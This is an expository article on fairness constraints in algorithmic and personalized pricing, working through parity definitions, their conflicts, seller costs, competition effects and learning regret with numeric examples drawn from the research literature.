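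Transparency can therefore cost a seller money, and it doesn't always benefit customers. In simulations by Su and Li, hiding the price difference widens it but also raises total surplus and total consumer surplus, because nobody suffers from knowing about it. In the running example, hiding the gap also raises total surplus, from about 61,960 to 62,570, but consumer surplus falls from about 21,600 to 20,860. Group A gains about 1,760 because its price returns to 60, while group B loses about 2,500. Whether customers as a whole want to see each other's prices depends on the market, and those who pay more are likely to want it most.

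### Comparing prices with friends

In practice people may learn only what their friends and relatives paid. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations*, model customers who compare their own price with the average price of the people they are connected to. Write Δ for the difference. The customer's chance of buying is

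(1 − η) × d,

where d is the chance if she made no comparison. If she pays more than her friends, η = tanh(βΔ), and if she pays less, η = tanh(αΔ). The function tanh is close to its input when the input is small and never goes beyond 1 or −1. Chen and colleagues assume that β is larger than α, so paying more than friends reduces demand by more than paying equally less would raise it.

If a member of group B pays 80 and has two friends in each group, her friends pay 70 on average, so Δ is 10. With a β of 0.01, her chance of buying falls by about 10%, from 42.9% to 38.6%. If all her friends were also in group B, Δ would be zero and the price gap between the groups wouldn't affect her.

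A seller that knows who is connected to whom can charge unequal prices to people who are unlikely to compare them. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work in which the seller had to keep the prices of any two connected customers close together. This made prices nearly uniform in most networks, because chains of connections link almost all customers. A penalty on demand restricts the seller less, because the seller can accept some lost sales in return for higher prices elsewhere.

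If two groups rarely mix, their members may never notice that one group pays more, and the seller then loses few sales however large the gap is. Racial and income groups often live apart, so resentment may do least to limit some of the price gaps that worry legislators most. Chen and colleagues therefore impose a separate limit on the difference between two protected groups' average prices. The neural network that sets their prices doesn't receive the protected trait as an input. They also train it to remove information that would reveal the trait indirectly, since a customer's friends and shopping habits can be proxies for it.

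## Four ways to define a fair price, and why they conflict

Chen and colleagues' pricing network must keep two groups' average prices close together. A regulator could just as reasonably want the same share of each group to buy, or both groups to gain equally from the product. In the running example, these aims require moving the same prices in opposite directions.

### The four definitions

Cohen and colleagues compare two groups on four measures. *V* is the valuation of a randomly chosen member of a group, *p* is the group's price, P denotes a probability and E denotes an average.

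| Rule | What must be equal | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Price parity | The price | p |
| Demand parity | The share who buy | P(V ≥ p) |
| Surplus parity | Average surplus, counting non-buyers as zero | E[max(V − p, 0)] |
| No-purchase parity | Average valuation of the people who don't buy | E[V given V < p] |

Price parity reflects the concern behind discrimination law, which in the US forbids lenders to charge people more because of their race or sex. Demand parity is about access. A college might set its fees so that students from every background are equally likely to enrol, and a health insurer might want every group to be equally able to afford care. Surplus parity means that both groups benefit equally. No-purchase parity is about harm to people priced out. If those in one group would have paid much more for a loan than those in the other, they have a stronger complaint.

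A rule doesn't have to demand exact equality. Cohen and colleagues define a *fairness level*, α, as the fraction of the gap that the seller must close. Write M for a group's value on the chosen measure and M* for its value at the prices the seller would choose without a rule. The seller must then satisfy

|M_A − M_B| ≤ (1 − α) × |M*_A − M*_B|.

If α is 0, the rule doesn't restrict the seller, and if α is 1, the groups must be equal. Without the rule, the seller in the running example would choose prices of 60 and 80, so price parity with an α of 0.5 allows a gap of up to 10. The same α would let a seller with an unrestricted gap of 200 keep a gap of 100. A regulator also has to work out what those unrestricted prices would have been. Chen and colleagues avoid both problems by stating their limit as an amount of money.

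### Testing the definitions

The table gives each measure at four pairs of prices, with group A's figure before group B's.

| Prices | Share who buy | Average surplus | Non-buyers' average valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 80 | 40%, 42.9% | 8, 12.9 | 30, 40 |
| 70 and 70 | 30%, 50% | 4.5, 17.5 | 35, 35 |
| 60 and 84 | 40%, 40% | 8, 11.2 | 30, 42 |
| 60 and 92.7 | 40%, 33.8% | 8, 8 | 30, 46.3 |

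Which group has a grievance depends on the measure of fairness. At the seller's own prices, group B pays 80 and group A pays 60, and group B's non-buyers want the product more than group A's do. But members of group A are slightly less likely to buy, and they get less surplus.

A common price of 70 satisfies price parity and no-purchase parity, but it leaves the other two gaps much wider than before, with 30% of A and 50% of B buying. To sell to 40% of each group, the seller has to charge A 60 and B 84, and that gap of 24 is wider than the one it would choose for itself. Elmachtoub and colleagues explain that price and demand rules conflict because the group with the higher price also buys more, so a price rule lowers that group's price and a demand rule raises it.

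Surplus parity requires an even wider price gap. If group A still pays 60, group B has to pay about 92.7, which makes the groups equal only by leaving B worse off, without helping A. The seller could instead keep B's price at 80 and cut A's to about 49, since either change satisfies the rule.

### Why all four can't hold

Cohen and colleagues prove that if two groups have different average valuations, no prices can satisfy all four rules exactly. The proof splits a group's average valuation into parts. A buyer's valuation is the price plus her surplus, so for any group

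average valuation = (share who don't buy × non-buyers' average valuation) + (share who buy × price) + average surplus.

At a price of 70, this gives 0.7 × 35 + 0.3 × 70 + 4.5 = 50 for group A and 0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 70 + 17.5 = 70 for group B, which are the correct averages. If some pair of prices satisfied all four rules, every quantity on the right-hand side would be the same for both groups, and so would their average valuations. Since the averages are 50 and 70, no such prices exist.

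For common kinds of demand, a seller usually can't satisfy even two of the rules at once. When valuations are spread evenly from zero, as in the running example, price parity and no-purchase parity can hold together, but no other pair can unless a price is zero or a group stops buying. Those two rules are equivalent in this case because non-buyers value the product at half the price on average. Equal shares require prices in proportion to the groups' highest valuations, such as prices of 60 and 84 when the highest valuations are 100 and 140, so the prices can't be equal. The surpluses also differ, because group B's buyers value the product further above the price they pay.

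With *exponential* valuations, where each price increase of 1 drives away the same percentage of the remaining buyers, no two of the rules can hold together at positive prices. If the two groups had such valuations, still averaging 50 and 70, then at a common price of 70 the non-buyers' valuations would average 27.1 in group A and 29.3 in group B, so the pair of rules that worked before would fail as well.

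Even when two groups have the same average valuation, charging them the same price and selling to the same share of each can leave them with unequal surplus. Cohen and colleagues compare a group with evenly spread valuations and a group with exponential valuations. If both averages are 50, a price of about 79.7 sells to 20.3% of each group. But average surplus is 2.1 in the first group and 10.2 in the second, because a few of the second group's members would pay much more than the price.

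These results apply to closing gaps completely, but a seller can narrow two gaps at once by charging everyone less. In the running example, lowering the prices from 60 and 80 to 40 and 55 reduces the price gap from 20 to 15 and the gap in purchase shares from 2.9 to 0.7 percentage points. The seller would not choose the lower prices on its own because it would earn much less.

### When prices differ within a group

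So far everyone in a group has paid the same price, but under personalized pricing they can pay different prices. Kallus and Zhou define several versions of price parity for this case. The strictest requires the distribution of prices to be the same in both groups, while a weaker version requires only equal average prices. If half of group A paid 50 and the other half 90, while everyone in group B paid 70, the averages would match, but the people paying 90 might still find their price unfair.

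Another version requires the same price for people with the same recorded features, whatever their group. The 2025 paper *Fairness-aware Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Strategic Buyers* uses a looser form that lets prices for such people differ by up to a set amount. The seller that knew only its customers' districts followed the strict form, but group B still paid about 7 more on average than group A. To equalize the averages, the seller would have to charge one price in both districts or break the same-features rule by charging A and B differently within each district.

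The two versions can move the same customer's price in opposite directions. Suppose group A pays less than group B on average, but A's few loyal customers pay more than B's loyal customers. A same-features rule lowers the price for A's loyal customers, while Cohen and colleagues show that a rule on average prices can raise it.

Kallus and Zhou also consider parity among buyers only, since customers who don't buy pay nothing. Researchers on random pricing draw a similar line between the average price a seller offers and the average price customers accept. In the district example, buyers pay an average of 64.7 in group A and 72.1 in group B, a slightly wider gap than in the offers. But buyer-only parity ignores anyone who refused because the price was too high. Kallus and Zhou's *access parity* covers those people by requiring equal purchase rates, as demand parity does. Some rules for advertising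 auctions apply the same idea to the share of each group that sees an ad.

A fairness rule can also compare individual customers instead of groups. *Utility Fairness in Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Demand Learning* (2023) limits the difference between two customers' prices to a small constant times the difference in how much they want the product, leaving price aside. This stops a seller from charging similar customers very different prices, but one group can still pay more if its members want the product more.

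### Protecting the worst-off group

A seller can satisfy any parity rule by making the better-off group worse off. Elmachtoub and colleagues contrast parity with rules they call *Rawlsian*, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged. The price rule caps the price that any group pays, and the demand rule sets a minimum for the share of each group that buys. Limits on rent increases and on what patients pay for insulin work like the price rule.

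In the running example, a cap of 70 lowers group B's price from 80 to 70 and leaves group A's at 60. A minimum share of 42% lowers A's price to 58 and doesn't affect B. By contrast, a seller that had to charge both groups the same price would choose about 68, raising group A's price.

The objection is that members of group B would still pay 10 more than members of A, and the experiments with discounts for other customers suggest that some members of B would mind. A regulator would also have to choose a suitable cap for every product, and a cap below the seller's cost would give the seller a reason to stop selling the product.

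### What sales records can't show

A seller's records show prices and purchases, but not surplus or non-buyers' valuations. Suppose 40% of group A buys at 60. If the buyers' valuations are spread evenly between 60 and 100, average surplus across the group is 8. If every buyer values the product at 65, average surplus is 2, but the sales records are the same. Kallus and Zhou point out that an observer can rank two customers' valuations only when one customer refused a price lower than the price the other accepted. The seller would have to test prices well above its usual ones to check surplus parity, and well below them to check no-purchase parity.

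Even an accurate valuation may be a poor guide to how much a product benefits someone. People who overestimate how often they will go to the gym are willing to pay too much for membership, so their measured surplus is too high. A poor household may have a low valuation for a vaccine because it has no money to spare, even if the vaccine would do it a lot of good.

Coker and Izaret (2020), in *Progressive Pricing*, separate the benefit of a product from the pain of paying for it. They imagine two subscribers to a business journal: Alice, who earns $25,000 a month and needs the journal for work, and Bob, a student with $2,500 a month. They assume that an extra dollar is worth less to people who have more money, measure well-being as the logarithm of income, and set the journal's benefit at 0.1 for Alice and 0.05 for Bob. Alice would then pay up to about $2,380 a month and Bob up to $122. If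 both pay $20, her surplus in dollars is 23 times his, but her net gain in well-being is only 2.4 times his. The $2,380 is hard to believe, so the example is best taken as an illustration of how far a surplus rule stated in money can be from equal benefit.

For these reasons, Kallus and Zhou define their main measures using only prices, purchases and later outcomes, such as whether a customer's health improved.

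### Arguments by type of good

The case for price parity in ordinary consumer goods is that customers can see a price gap and regulators can check it. Parity also protects people from paying extra because of social expectations. Kallus and Zhou cite a New York City study that found that women paid 7% more on average for comparable products, and describe pink razors that cost more than identical ones in other colours.

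Marcoux (2006), in *Much Ado About Price Discrimination*, argues that equal prices don't treat buyers equally. If a widget sells for $20, a buyer who values it at $50 gains $30 and one who values it at $25 gains $5, so equal benefit would require unequal prices. He adds that if fairness means applying one rule to everybody, "charge each customer the most she will pay" is also one rule. Buyers do benefit equally under that rule, but only because the seller takes nearly all of each buyer's gain.

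Coker and Izaret propose a milder scheme in which each customer pays a fraction of the most she would pay. When the journal charges Alice $35 and Bob $5, it still earns $40, and the subscribers' combined gain rises from 0.1412 to 0.1466. In *Does Price Personalization Ethically Outperform Unitary Pricing?* (2024), Mazrekaj, Verhagen and colleagues show in simulations that this improvement depends on the chosen numbers, and that fairly small amounts of resentment or dislike of surveillance can make a single price better if the aim is the largest total gain. Unequal prices can still do better if the aim is equality. In the journal example, the improvement of 0.0054 would disappear if Bob minded being profiled as much as losing $13.50 a month, but Alice would have to mind as much as losing $135, which seems a lot for a $15 price difference.

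Steinberg (2019), in *Big Data and Personalized Pricing*, accepts that personalized prices could make welfare and resources more equal, but objects that they undermine customers' equal standing. People can see who gets a pensioner's bus fare and why, but they usually can't see why an algorithm charged them more or do anything about it, and they lose much of their ability to shop around.

In lending and insurance, customers differ in how much they cost to serve as well as in how much they are willing to pay. Equal average interest rates across groups would make safe borrowers pay for risky ones, so Kallus and Zhou favour the same-features rule there. The rule's weakness is that its fairness depends on which features are used. They cite a test by Bartlett and colleagues that lets a lender use a variable linked to race only through credit risk, but not one that still predicts race after accounting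 for risk.

*Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets* (2025) adopts demand parity instead, on the grounds that access matters in credit, health care and education. Equal access to credit is harder to defend when members of one group are more likely to default, because borrowers may be worse off with a loan they can't repay.

For vaccines and other goods with wide public benefits, Kallus and Zhou prioritize access over equal prices. They reanalysed a Swedish survey that asked people whether they would buy a vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis, a brain infection, at prices from 100 to 1,000 kronor. They estimate that 24.2% of low-income people would buy at the most profitable single price and 27.5% under personalized prices, which would also raise revenue slightly. Price parity would forbid these personalized prices. The survey question was hypothetical, so real purchases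 might differ. Equal purchase rates also aren't an ideal target for this vaccine, because people who live among more ticks need it more.

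## What a fairness rule costs when demand is known

Suppose a regulator requires price parity in the running example and the seller knows both demand curves. Without the rule, the seller would charge group A 60 and group B 80. The rule forces it to raise A's price, cut B's, or do both. Either change reduces profit by an amount that depends on the shape of that group's profit curve.

### The cost of closing the gap

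With linear demand, the profit from a group is a parabola that peaks at the best price. If a group has *N* members and a highest valuation of *b*, moving the price *x* away from its best level loses

(N/b) × x².

For group A this is 10x², so a price of 70 loses 1,000. For group B it is about 7.14x².

To close a fraction α of the gap, the seller raises A's price by *x* and cuts B's by *y*, where x + y = 20α. It picks the combination with the smallest loss,

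10x² + 7.14y².

The seller loses the least profit when moving either price slightly further would reduce profit by the same amount, so 10x = 7.14y. This gives x = 8.33α and y = 11.67α. Group B's price moves further because its profit curve is flatter. The total loss is 1,667α².

At full parity, the seller charges everybody 68.33 and loses 1,667, or 4.0% of its profit. If it only has to halve the gap, it charges 64.17 and 74.17 and loses 417, or 1.0%. Closing the second half of the gap therefore costs three times as much as closing the first half. The same pattern holds for any two groups with linear demand, as long as both keep buying. Write *G* for the gap the seller would choose and *k* for N/b in each group. The loss is

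α² × G² × (k_A × k_B)/(k_A + k_B).

Doubling the original gap quadruples the cost. The cost is low when one group is small, but that group's price then changes the most. If group A had only 100 members, full parity would cost the seller about 1.3% of its profit, and the single price would be 77.5, close to what group B already paid.

These figures leave out resentment. If enough customers know about the gap and mind it, the seller gives up less by closing it.

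### Who gains

Under full parity, group B's consumer surplus rises by about 5,486 and group A's falls by about 2,986. Customers as a whole gain 2,500, the seller loses 1,667, and social welfare rises by about 833. Total sales stay the same, but some move from members of A who value the product at between 60 and 68 to members of B who value it at between 68 and 80.

Halving the gap raises social welfare by 625, which is three quarters of the gain from full parity, at a quarter of the cost to the seller. Cohen and colleagues find the same pattern for linear demand in general, and they suggest it could persuade regulators that a small amount of price fairness is worthwhile.

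The table shows what happens when the seller must satisfy each of the four parity rules exactly and chooses the prices that cost it least.

| Rule | Prices for A and B | Seller's loss | A's surplus | B's surplus | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price or no-purchase parity | 68.3 and 68.3 | 1,667 (4.0%) | −2,986 | +5,486 | +833 |
| Demand parity | 58.3 and 81.7 | 48 (0.1%) | +681 | −704 | −71 |
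| Surplus parity | 54.6 and 86.3 | 573 (1.4%) | +2,285 | −2,572 | −860 |

Demand parity costs the seller little because the prices it would choose without the rule nearly satisfy it, with 40% of A and 42.9% of B buying. If the product cost nothing to supply, half of each group would buy at the most profitable prices and the rule would cost the seller nothing. In this example, though, the rule widens the price gap from 20 to 23.3. The seller sells about five more units, but social welfare falls because some sales move from people in B who value the product at about 81 to people in A who value it at about 59.

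Cohen and colleagues prove that these effects go in the same direction for any two groups whose valuations are spread evenly from zero. Tightening a demand rule always lowers profit, consumer surplus and social welfare, and a surplus rule always makes welfare lower than it would be without the rule. Tightening a no-purchase rule always raises welfare. Price parity raises welfare at first but can lower it if the rule is too strict.

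Social welfare, however, gives a dollar the same weight no matter who receives it. Demand parity moves about 700 from group B to group A at a total cost of 71. If A is poor and the product is a vaccine, a regulator could reasonably accept that trade-off.

### When the seller gives up on the poorer group

In the running example, group A keeps buying under full parity. Now suppose 500 people have valuations between 0 and 100 and 1,500 have valuations between 0 and 300, with a cost of 20 as before. At the best prices, 60 and 160, the seller earns 8,000 from the poorer group and 98,000 from the richer one.

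The formula puts the cost of closing the gap at 25,000α². The seller can also comply by charging everybody 160, which loses the poorer group entirely but keeps all the profit from the richer group. This costs 8,000, which is less than 25,000α² when α is above about 0.57.

A seller that has to close 56% of the price gap therefore charges the poorer group about 88 and the richer group about 132. If it has to close 57%, it charges everybody 160. At full parity, the seller's profit is 7.5% lower than with no rule, and no customer is better off. The richer group pays the same as before, and the 200 members of the poorer group who used to buy no longer buy. Social welfare is 12,000 lower than with no rule, whereas under the 56% rule it is about 10,000 higher.

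Proposition 2 of Cohen and colleagues gives the threshold. Write d₀ and d₁ for the sizes of the poorer and richer groups, b₀ and b₁ for their highest valuations, and *c* for the cost. The seller keeps serving both groups as long as α is no more than

√((d₀b₁ + d₁b₀)/(d₁b₀)) × (b₀ − c)/(b₁ − b₀).

In this example the square root is √2 and the fraction is 80/200, which gives 0.57. In the running example the formula gives a threshold of about 3.1, and since α can't exceed 1, the seller never stops selling to group A. The threshold falls as the richer group grows relative to the poorer one, and as the difference between their valuations widens.

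A regulator would have trouble using this formula, because it would need to know both demand curves. If it guesses slightly too high, it gets the worst result instead of the best one. A cap on the highest price avoids the problem. For example, a cap of 130 would cost the seller 4,500 and leave the poorer group's price at 60.

Under no-purchase parity, the seller can't comply just by raising the poorer group's price, because once nobody in that group buys, its non-buyers' average valuation stays at 50. The seller has to cut the richer group's price to 100 so that the richer group's non-buyers also average 50. This lowers its profit by 26,000, or nearly a quarter. The richer group gains 51,000 and social welfare rises by 21,000. The rule looks best by total welfare, but nobody in the poorer group, which it was meant to help, buys the product, and the group's members lose the 4,000 of surplus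 they had before.

### Other demand curves and more groups

The cost of parity depends on how valuations are distributed. If valuations in the running example were exponential instead of evenly spread, with the same averages, the seller's best prices would be 70 and 90. Halving the gap would then cost the seller 0.3% of its profit and raise social welfare by about 218. Full parity would cost 1.4% of profit and leave welfare about 16 lower than with no rule. About a fifth of group A would still buy, so a strict rule can slightly reduce welfare without driving a group out of the market.

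Cohen and colleagues prove that with exponential valuations, as with linear demand, a small amount of price or no-purchase parity raises social welfare, while a small amount of demand or surplus parity lowers it. When they tested two other common demand curves by computer, the pattern also held for logistic demand, in which the share of customers who buy falls along an S-shaped curve as the price rises. It was less reliable for log-log demand, in which a 1% price increase always loses the same percentage of buyers, and demand parity sometimes raised welfare. With curved demand, a strict no-purchase rule could also lower welfare, which never happens with linear demand.

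With more than two groups, Cohen and colleagues require the gap between every pair to be at most (1 − α) times the largest gap the seller would choose without the rule. Their linear results for demand, surplus and no-purchase parity still hold. Price parity raises welfare as long as every group keeps buying. If the seller drops one group, welfare can be lower than with no rule, but it can also be higher because the rule may still lower prices for some remaining groups.

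With many groups, parity can cost the seller almost all of its revenue. Suppose there are ten groups of equal size and the product costs nothing to supply. Everybody in a group has about the same valuation, which is 100 in the first group, 100/2 in the second, 100/3 in the third and so on down to 10 in the tenth. With a price for each group, the seller earns about 29 per customer. With a single price it earns at most 10, because a tenth of the customers buy at a price of 100, a fifth buy at 50, and no other price earns more. Parity therefore costs about two thirds of the revenue, and the share lost approaches 100% as the number of groups grows.

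Bergemann, Castro and Weintraub (2019), in *Third-Degree Price Discrimination Versus Uniform Pricing*, use an example like this to show how bad a single price can be. They also prove that a single price keeps at least half of the profit from group pricing, however many groups there are, if valuations in every group run from zero to the same maximum and each group's profit curve is concave (its slope keeps falling as the price rises).

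The proof uses the price halfway between the cost and the highest valuation. A concave profit curve lies on or above the straight lines from its peak down to zero profit at the cost and at the highest valuation. Wherever the peak is, one of these lines is at least half as high as the peak at the halfway price, so that price earns at least half of the best profit from every group. No better guarantee is possible under these conditions, but a typical loss can be much smaller. The running example doesn't meet the conditions, because the groups' highest valuations differ, but its seller still keeps 96% of the profit.

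These models also assume that one customer's purchase doesn't affect another's demand. *Price Regulation and Network Spillovers* (2025) drops that assumption. If a ban on price discrimination lowers the price for customers whose purchases encourage many others to buy, the extra demand can outweigh the effect of higher prices for less influential customers.

### Pricing without the group label

Many sellers can't legally set prices by race or sex, or choose not to. Even when prices ignore these attributes, one group can pay more on average than another. In the example of the two districts, group B paid about 7 more on average than group A under such pricing.

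In that example, the seller's profit is 40,637, which is 1,077 less than with a separate price for each group and 589 more than with a single price. Removing the group label therefore eliminates about two thirds of the profit gain from group pricing. It also eliminates about two thirds of the price gap.

Removing the label widens the gap in access. With a price for each group, the share who buy is 2.9 percentage points higher in B than in A. With district prices, 34.6% of A and 48.2% of B buy, a gap of 13.6 points. If the seller then had to equalize the shares without using the label, its most profitable prices would be about 48 in the north and 85 in the south, and it would lose 3,995, or 9.6% of its profit. The same rule reduces profit by 48 when the seller can see who belongs to which group.

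Kallus and Zhou derive a lower bound on what a seller loses by ignoring the label. They assume that both groups' demand falls by the same amount, β, for each unit of price, but that their baseline demand, the demand at a price of zero, may differ. Write *V* for the variance of baseline demand among people with the same recorded data, averaged over all customers. The loss in revenue per customer is at least

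V/(4β).

Suppose that two equally large groups have identical recorded data. Demand is 0.8 − 0.01p in one and 1 − 0.01p in the other, and the product costs nothing to supply. If the seller uses the group label, it charges them 40 and 50 and earns 20.5 per customer. Without the label, it charges everyone 45 and earns 20.25. *V* and β are both 0.01, so the bound is 0.25, exactly the amount lost. If the recorded data predicted baseline demand perfectly, *V* would be zero and ignoring the label would cost the seller nothing, but it would also do the least to close the price gap.

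Kallus and Zhou also find that a seller required to equalize average prices earns less if it can't use the group label. In a special case where the groups differ only in their recorded characteristics, some customers in both groups would pay less if the seller could use the label. A law that bans both use of the label and unequal average prices may therefore cost sellers more than necessary and raise prices for some of the people it is meant to protect.

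Another kind of fairness rule restricts only the prices a seller charges, whatever data it uses to set them. Strack and Yang (2025), in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, study such a rule for a seller that knows the most each customer would pay. Among customers who cost the same to serve, the seller must charge two protected groups the same distribution of prices.

The seller does best by pairing each member of one group with a member of the other and charging both the same price. Suppose that group A has two members, who value a product at 40 and 80, and group B has two members, who value it at 60 and 120. Each unit costs the seller 20. With no rule, each customer pays her full valuation and the seller earns 220. Under the rule, the seller pairs the customer who values the product at 40 with the one who values it at 120 and charges them 120, so only the second buys. The seller charges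 the other pair 60, and both buy. Each group faces one price of 120 and one of 60, as the rule requires. The seller earns 180, compared with 120 from the best single price.

The customer who values the product at 80 gains 20, and the one who values it at 40 can no longer buy. Strack and Yang prove that, in general, people with high valuations pay their full valuation, people in the middle keep some surplus, and people with low valuations go without. Either group can gain more, so the rule may not favour the group it was written for. If the prices that buyers actually pay must also have the same distribution in both groups, the group with lower valuations does worse and the other does better.

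### Estimates from surveys and simulations

Kallus and Zhou also used the Swedish vaccine survey to estimate what a seller gains by varying its prices. They estimated demand from the answers and calculated the best prices under three systems.

| Pricing | Estimated revenue | Low-income people who buy |
|---|---|---|
| One price for everyone | 313,600 | 24.2% |
| One price per income group | 282,200 | 26.7% |
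| Personalized prices | 318,800 | 27.5% |

The revenue reported for income-based prices can't be right if all three figures use the same demand estimates. A seller can always charge both income groups the same price, so its best pair of prices should earn at least as much as its best single price. The discrepancy probably comes from how Kallus and Zhou estimated demand or added up revenue, and it weakens their conclusion that a seller wouldn't choose income-based prices. Their finding about low-income people is more plausible. Revenue from that group hardly changes near the price that maximizes it, so a seller could cut the price and reach many more of them with little loss of revenue.

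Kallus and Zhou's other case is a microfinance lender that had offered repeat borrowers randomly chosen interest rates. They used half the data to learn a rule that set rates from borrowers' income, demographics, location and loan history, a quarter to estimate demand, and a quarter to test the rule. The rule's estimated revenue was higher than that of any single rate. More women and low-income people borrowed under the rule than at the best single rate of about 7.2%, while fewer higher-income people did. The lender never used the rule, so both results are predictions from a model.

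Elmachtoub and colleagues simulated 1,000 customers with individual characteristics and made the seller close the gap in average prices between two groups.

| Share of the price gap closed | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit lost | 0.08% | 0.39% | 0.92% | 1.68% | 2.66% |

These losses stay close to the α² pattern, even though each customer now has her own price. At full parity, consumer surplus was 8.4% higher and social welfare 1.0% higher than with no rule. Demand parity cost 0.07% and left consumers slightly worse off.

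The cost also depends on whether the seller applies the rule to its prices or to its demand model. In these results, the seller estimated demand as usual and adjusted only the prices. When it instead had to choose a demand model whose most profitable prices satisfied the rule, full price parity cost 6.96% of profit. The model became less personalized as the rule tightened, until everyone faced the same price. Consumer surplus was 22.4% higher. Adjusting prices afterwards costs the seller less because it keeps price differences within each group.

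Elmachtoub and colleagues also point out that a rule can raise profit if the seller has misjudged demand. Suppose the software in the running example estimates group B's highest valuation at 160 instead of 140. It will then charge B 90 and lose about 714 in profit. A cap of 80 would correct the mistake and benefit both the seller and its customers. Nobody could count on this, because a cap set without regard to demand is just as likely to bind on a seller whose prices are already right.

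A seller can always comply with any price parity rule by charging everybody the same price, so the rule can't cost it more than it gains from charging different prices. In the vaccine study, personalized prices earned 1.7% more than a single price. At ZipRecruiter, they earned about 10% more in the trial with a $499 cap, so a ban would have cost at most 9% of revenue. By the model's estimate, it would have cost about 16% without the cap. The gains of 2% to 5% that software vendors described to the FTC suggest a lower maximum cost. Even those gains may include the benefit of correcting a badly chosen single price, which a seller could keep under any rule.

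A limit on the gap between two groups should cost less than a complete ban, since the seller can still vary prices within each group. Chen and colleagues found in experiments with social networks that personalized pricing earned more than a single price even with a limit on the gap between protected groups. However, none of these estimates comes from a seller that has operated under such a rule, and real sellers might respond by changing their products, fees or discounts.

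### When sellers compete

A single seller that knows demand always loses profit under a binding fairness rule if customers don't react to the price gap between groups. Competing sellers can gain, because the rule restricts their rivals too. *Fairness Regulation of Prices in Competitive Markets* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) models two firms and two markets, with customers in each market loyal to a different firm. Each firm charges its loyal customers more and offers lower prices to attract its rival's, which regulators call a *loyalty penalty*. The rule limits the difference between a firm's two prices.

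When competition is intense, the rule can leave both firms and customers better off. To undercut its rival, a firm must also lower its price for loyal customers, so it has less reason to start a price war. Xingyu Fu, one of the researchers, says in Dynamic Business' *The balancing act of regulating loyalty penalties* that customers also benefit because they no longer have to keep switching firms to get a good price.

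When competition is weak, the same rule can hurt customers. It makes poaching customers with a discount less attractive to either firm, and prices can then rise as high as if the firms had colluded. Yang and colleagues conclude that regulators should study how competitive a market is before they impose a limit. They also consider combining the limit with a cap on the price itself, which would stop firms from closing the price gap by charging everyone more.

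The loyalty penalty often falls on vulnerable people. Fu says that 32% of those who pay it in the UK insurance market are over 65, compared with 23% of the general population. If firms respond to a fairness rule by raising prices for new customers, the older customers may pay no less than before, and people who used to shop around will pay more.

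## What fairness costs while the algorithm is still learning

The cost calculations so far assume the seller knows how many people in each group would buy at each price. A real pricing system has to learn this by trying prices, and a fairness rule limits which prices it can try.

### Regret

Researchers measure the cost of not knowing demand as *regret*, which is the profit the seller would have earned by charging, from the start, the best prices the fairness rule allows, minus the profit it earned. Regret therefore comes on top of the profit the rule would cost a seller who already knew demand.

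Suppose one member of each group arrives in each selling period, and a rule makes the seller close half of the price gap in the running example. A seller that knew demand would charge 64.17 and 74.17 and earn about 41.30 per period. A seller that doesn't know demand and charges both groups 50 for the first 100 periods earns 34.29 per period, so its regret reaches 701. After that, regret keeps growing until the seller switches to the best permitted prices, even if the prices it charges are only slightly wrong.

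Without a fairness rule, good algorithms keep regret over *T* periods to about √T, or 1,000 units after a million periods, where a unit is roughly the profit at stake in one period. This is possible because profit is nearly flat around the best price, so a price that is off by a small amount *e* loses only about e². After *t* periods the algorithm can estimate the best price to within about t^(−1/4), so it loses about 1/√t per period. Over *T* periods, these losses add up to a total proportional to √T.

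### Learning how large a gap the rule permits

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness-aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models*, study a seller that must close a fraction of the price gap it would otherwise choose between two groups. They don't assume that demand is linear or follows any other formula. The seller doesn't know the unconstrained gap at the start, so their algorithm has three stages.

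The seller first finds the best unrestricted price for each group, charging both groups the same price during these tests so that it can't break the rule. Suppose it knows that group A's best price is between 20 and 110. It tries 50 and 80, which divide that range into thirds. Group A yields 15 per member at 50 and 12 at 80, so its best price must be below 80. The seller then tries 40 and 60, finds that 60 earns more, and rules out everything below 40. It keeps narrowing the range, then does the same for group B. These tests are expensive because group B also pays the prices being tested on group A. At 40, for example, group B yields 14.29 per member instead of up to 25.71.

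Next, the seller estimates the gap and subtracts a safety margin. If the result is 18 when the true gap is 20, the seller keeps prices 9 apart under a rule to close half the gap. It tries pairs of prices 9 apart, such as 60 and 69 or 65 and 74, and finds that the most profitable pair is about 64.6 and 73.6. It charges those prices for all the remaining periods.

With a gap of 9 instead of the permitted 10, the seller loses an extra 0.0875 per period. With a gap of 9.9, it would lose about a tenth as much. Without a rule, making the error in group A's price ten times smaller makes the loss a hundred times smaller. The rule keeps the seller away from the flat top of the profit curves, so small errors cost more than they would without it.

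If the first stage lasts *a* periods, it costs an amount proportional to *a* and leaves an error of about a^(−1/4) in the estimated gap. The seller then loses about that much in every later period. Total regret is roughly

a + T × a^(−1/4),

which is smallest when *a* is about T^(4/5). Regret is then also about T^(4/5), or 63,000 units after a million periods.

Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better across all possible demand curves. They construct two markets that differ only in how the first group responds to very low prices. The first group's best price differs slightly between the two markets, so the permitted price gap does too. To tell the markets apart, the seller has to charge the first group low prices far from the best permitted ones, losing a fixed amount each time. If it doesn't try those low prices, it may keep the two groups' prices too close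 together permanently.

| Rule | Regret grows as | After 1 million periods | After 100 million periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, or full price parity | T^(1/2) | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Gap limited to a fixed amount of money | T^(2/3) or less | 10,000 | 215,000 |
| Gap reduced by a set fraction | T^(4/5) | 63,000 | 2,500,000 |

These figures leave out constants, which matter a great deal. When the rule closes half the gap, the proof shows only that regret in some markets must be at least about 100 units after a million periods, so the true minimum could be far below 63,000. The algorithm's tests are also far too long to use as written. Even if the constants that describe demand all equal 1, testing a single price takes about 22 million periods when the seller has only a million. A real seller would have to shorten the tests and accept a weaker guarantee. In simulations with up to a million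 periods, regret grew at about the predicted rate or more slowly.

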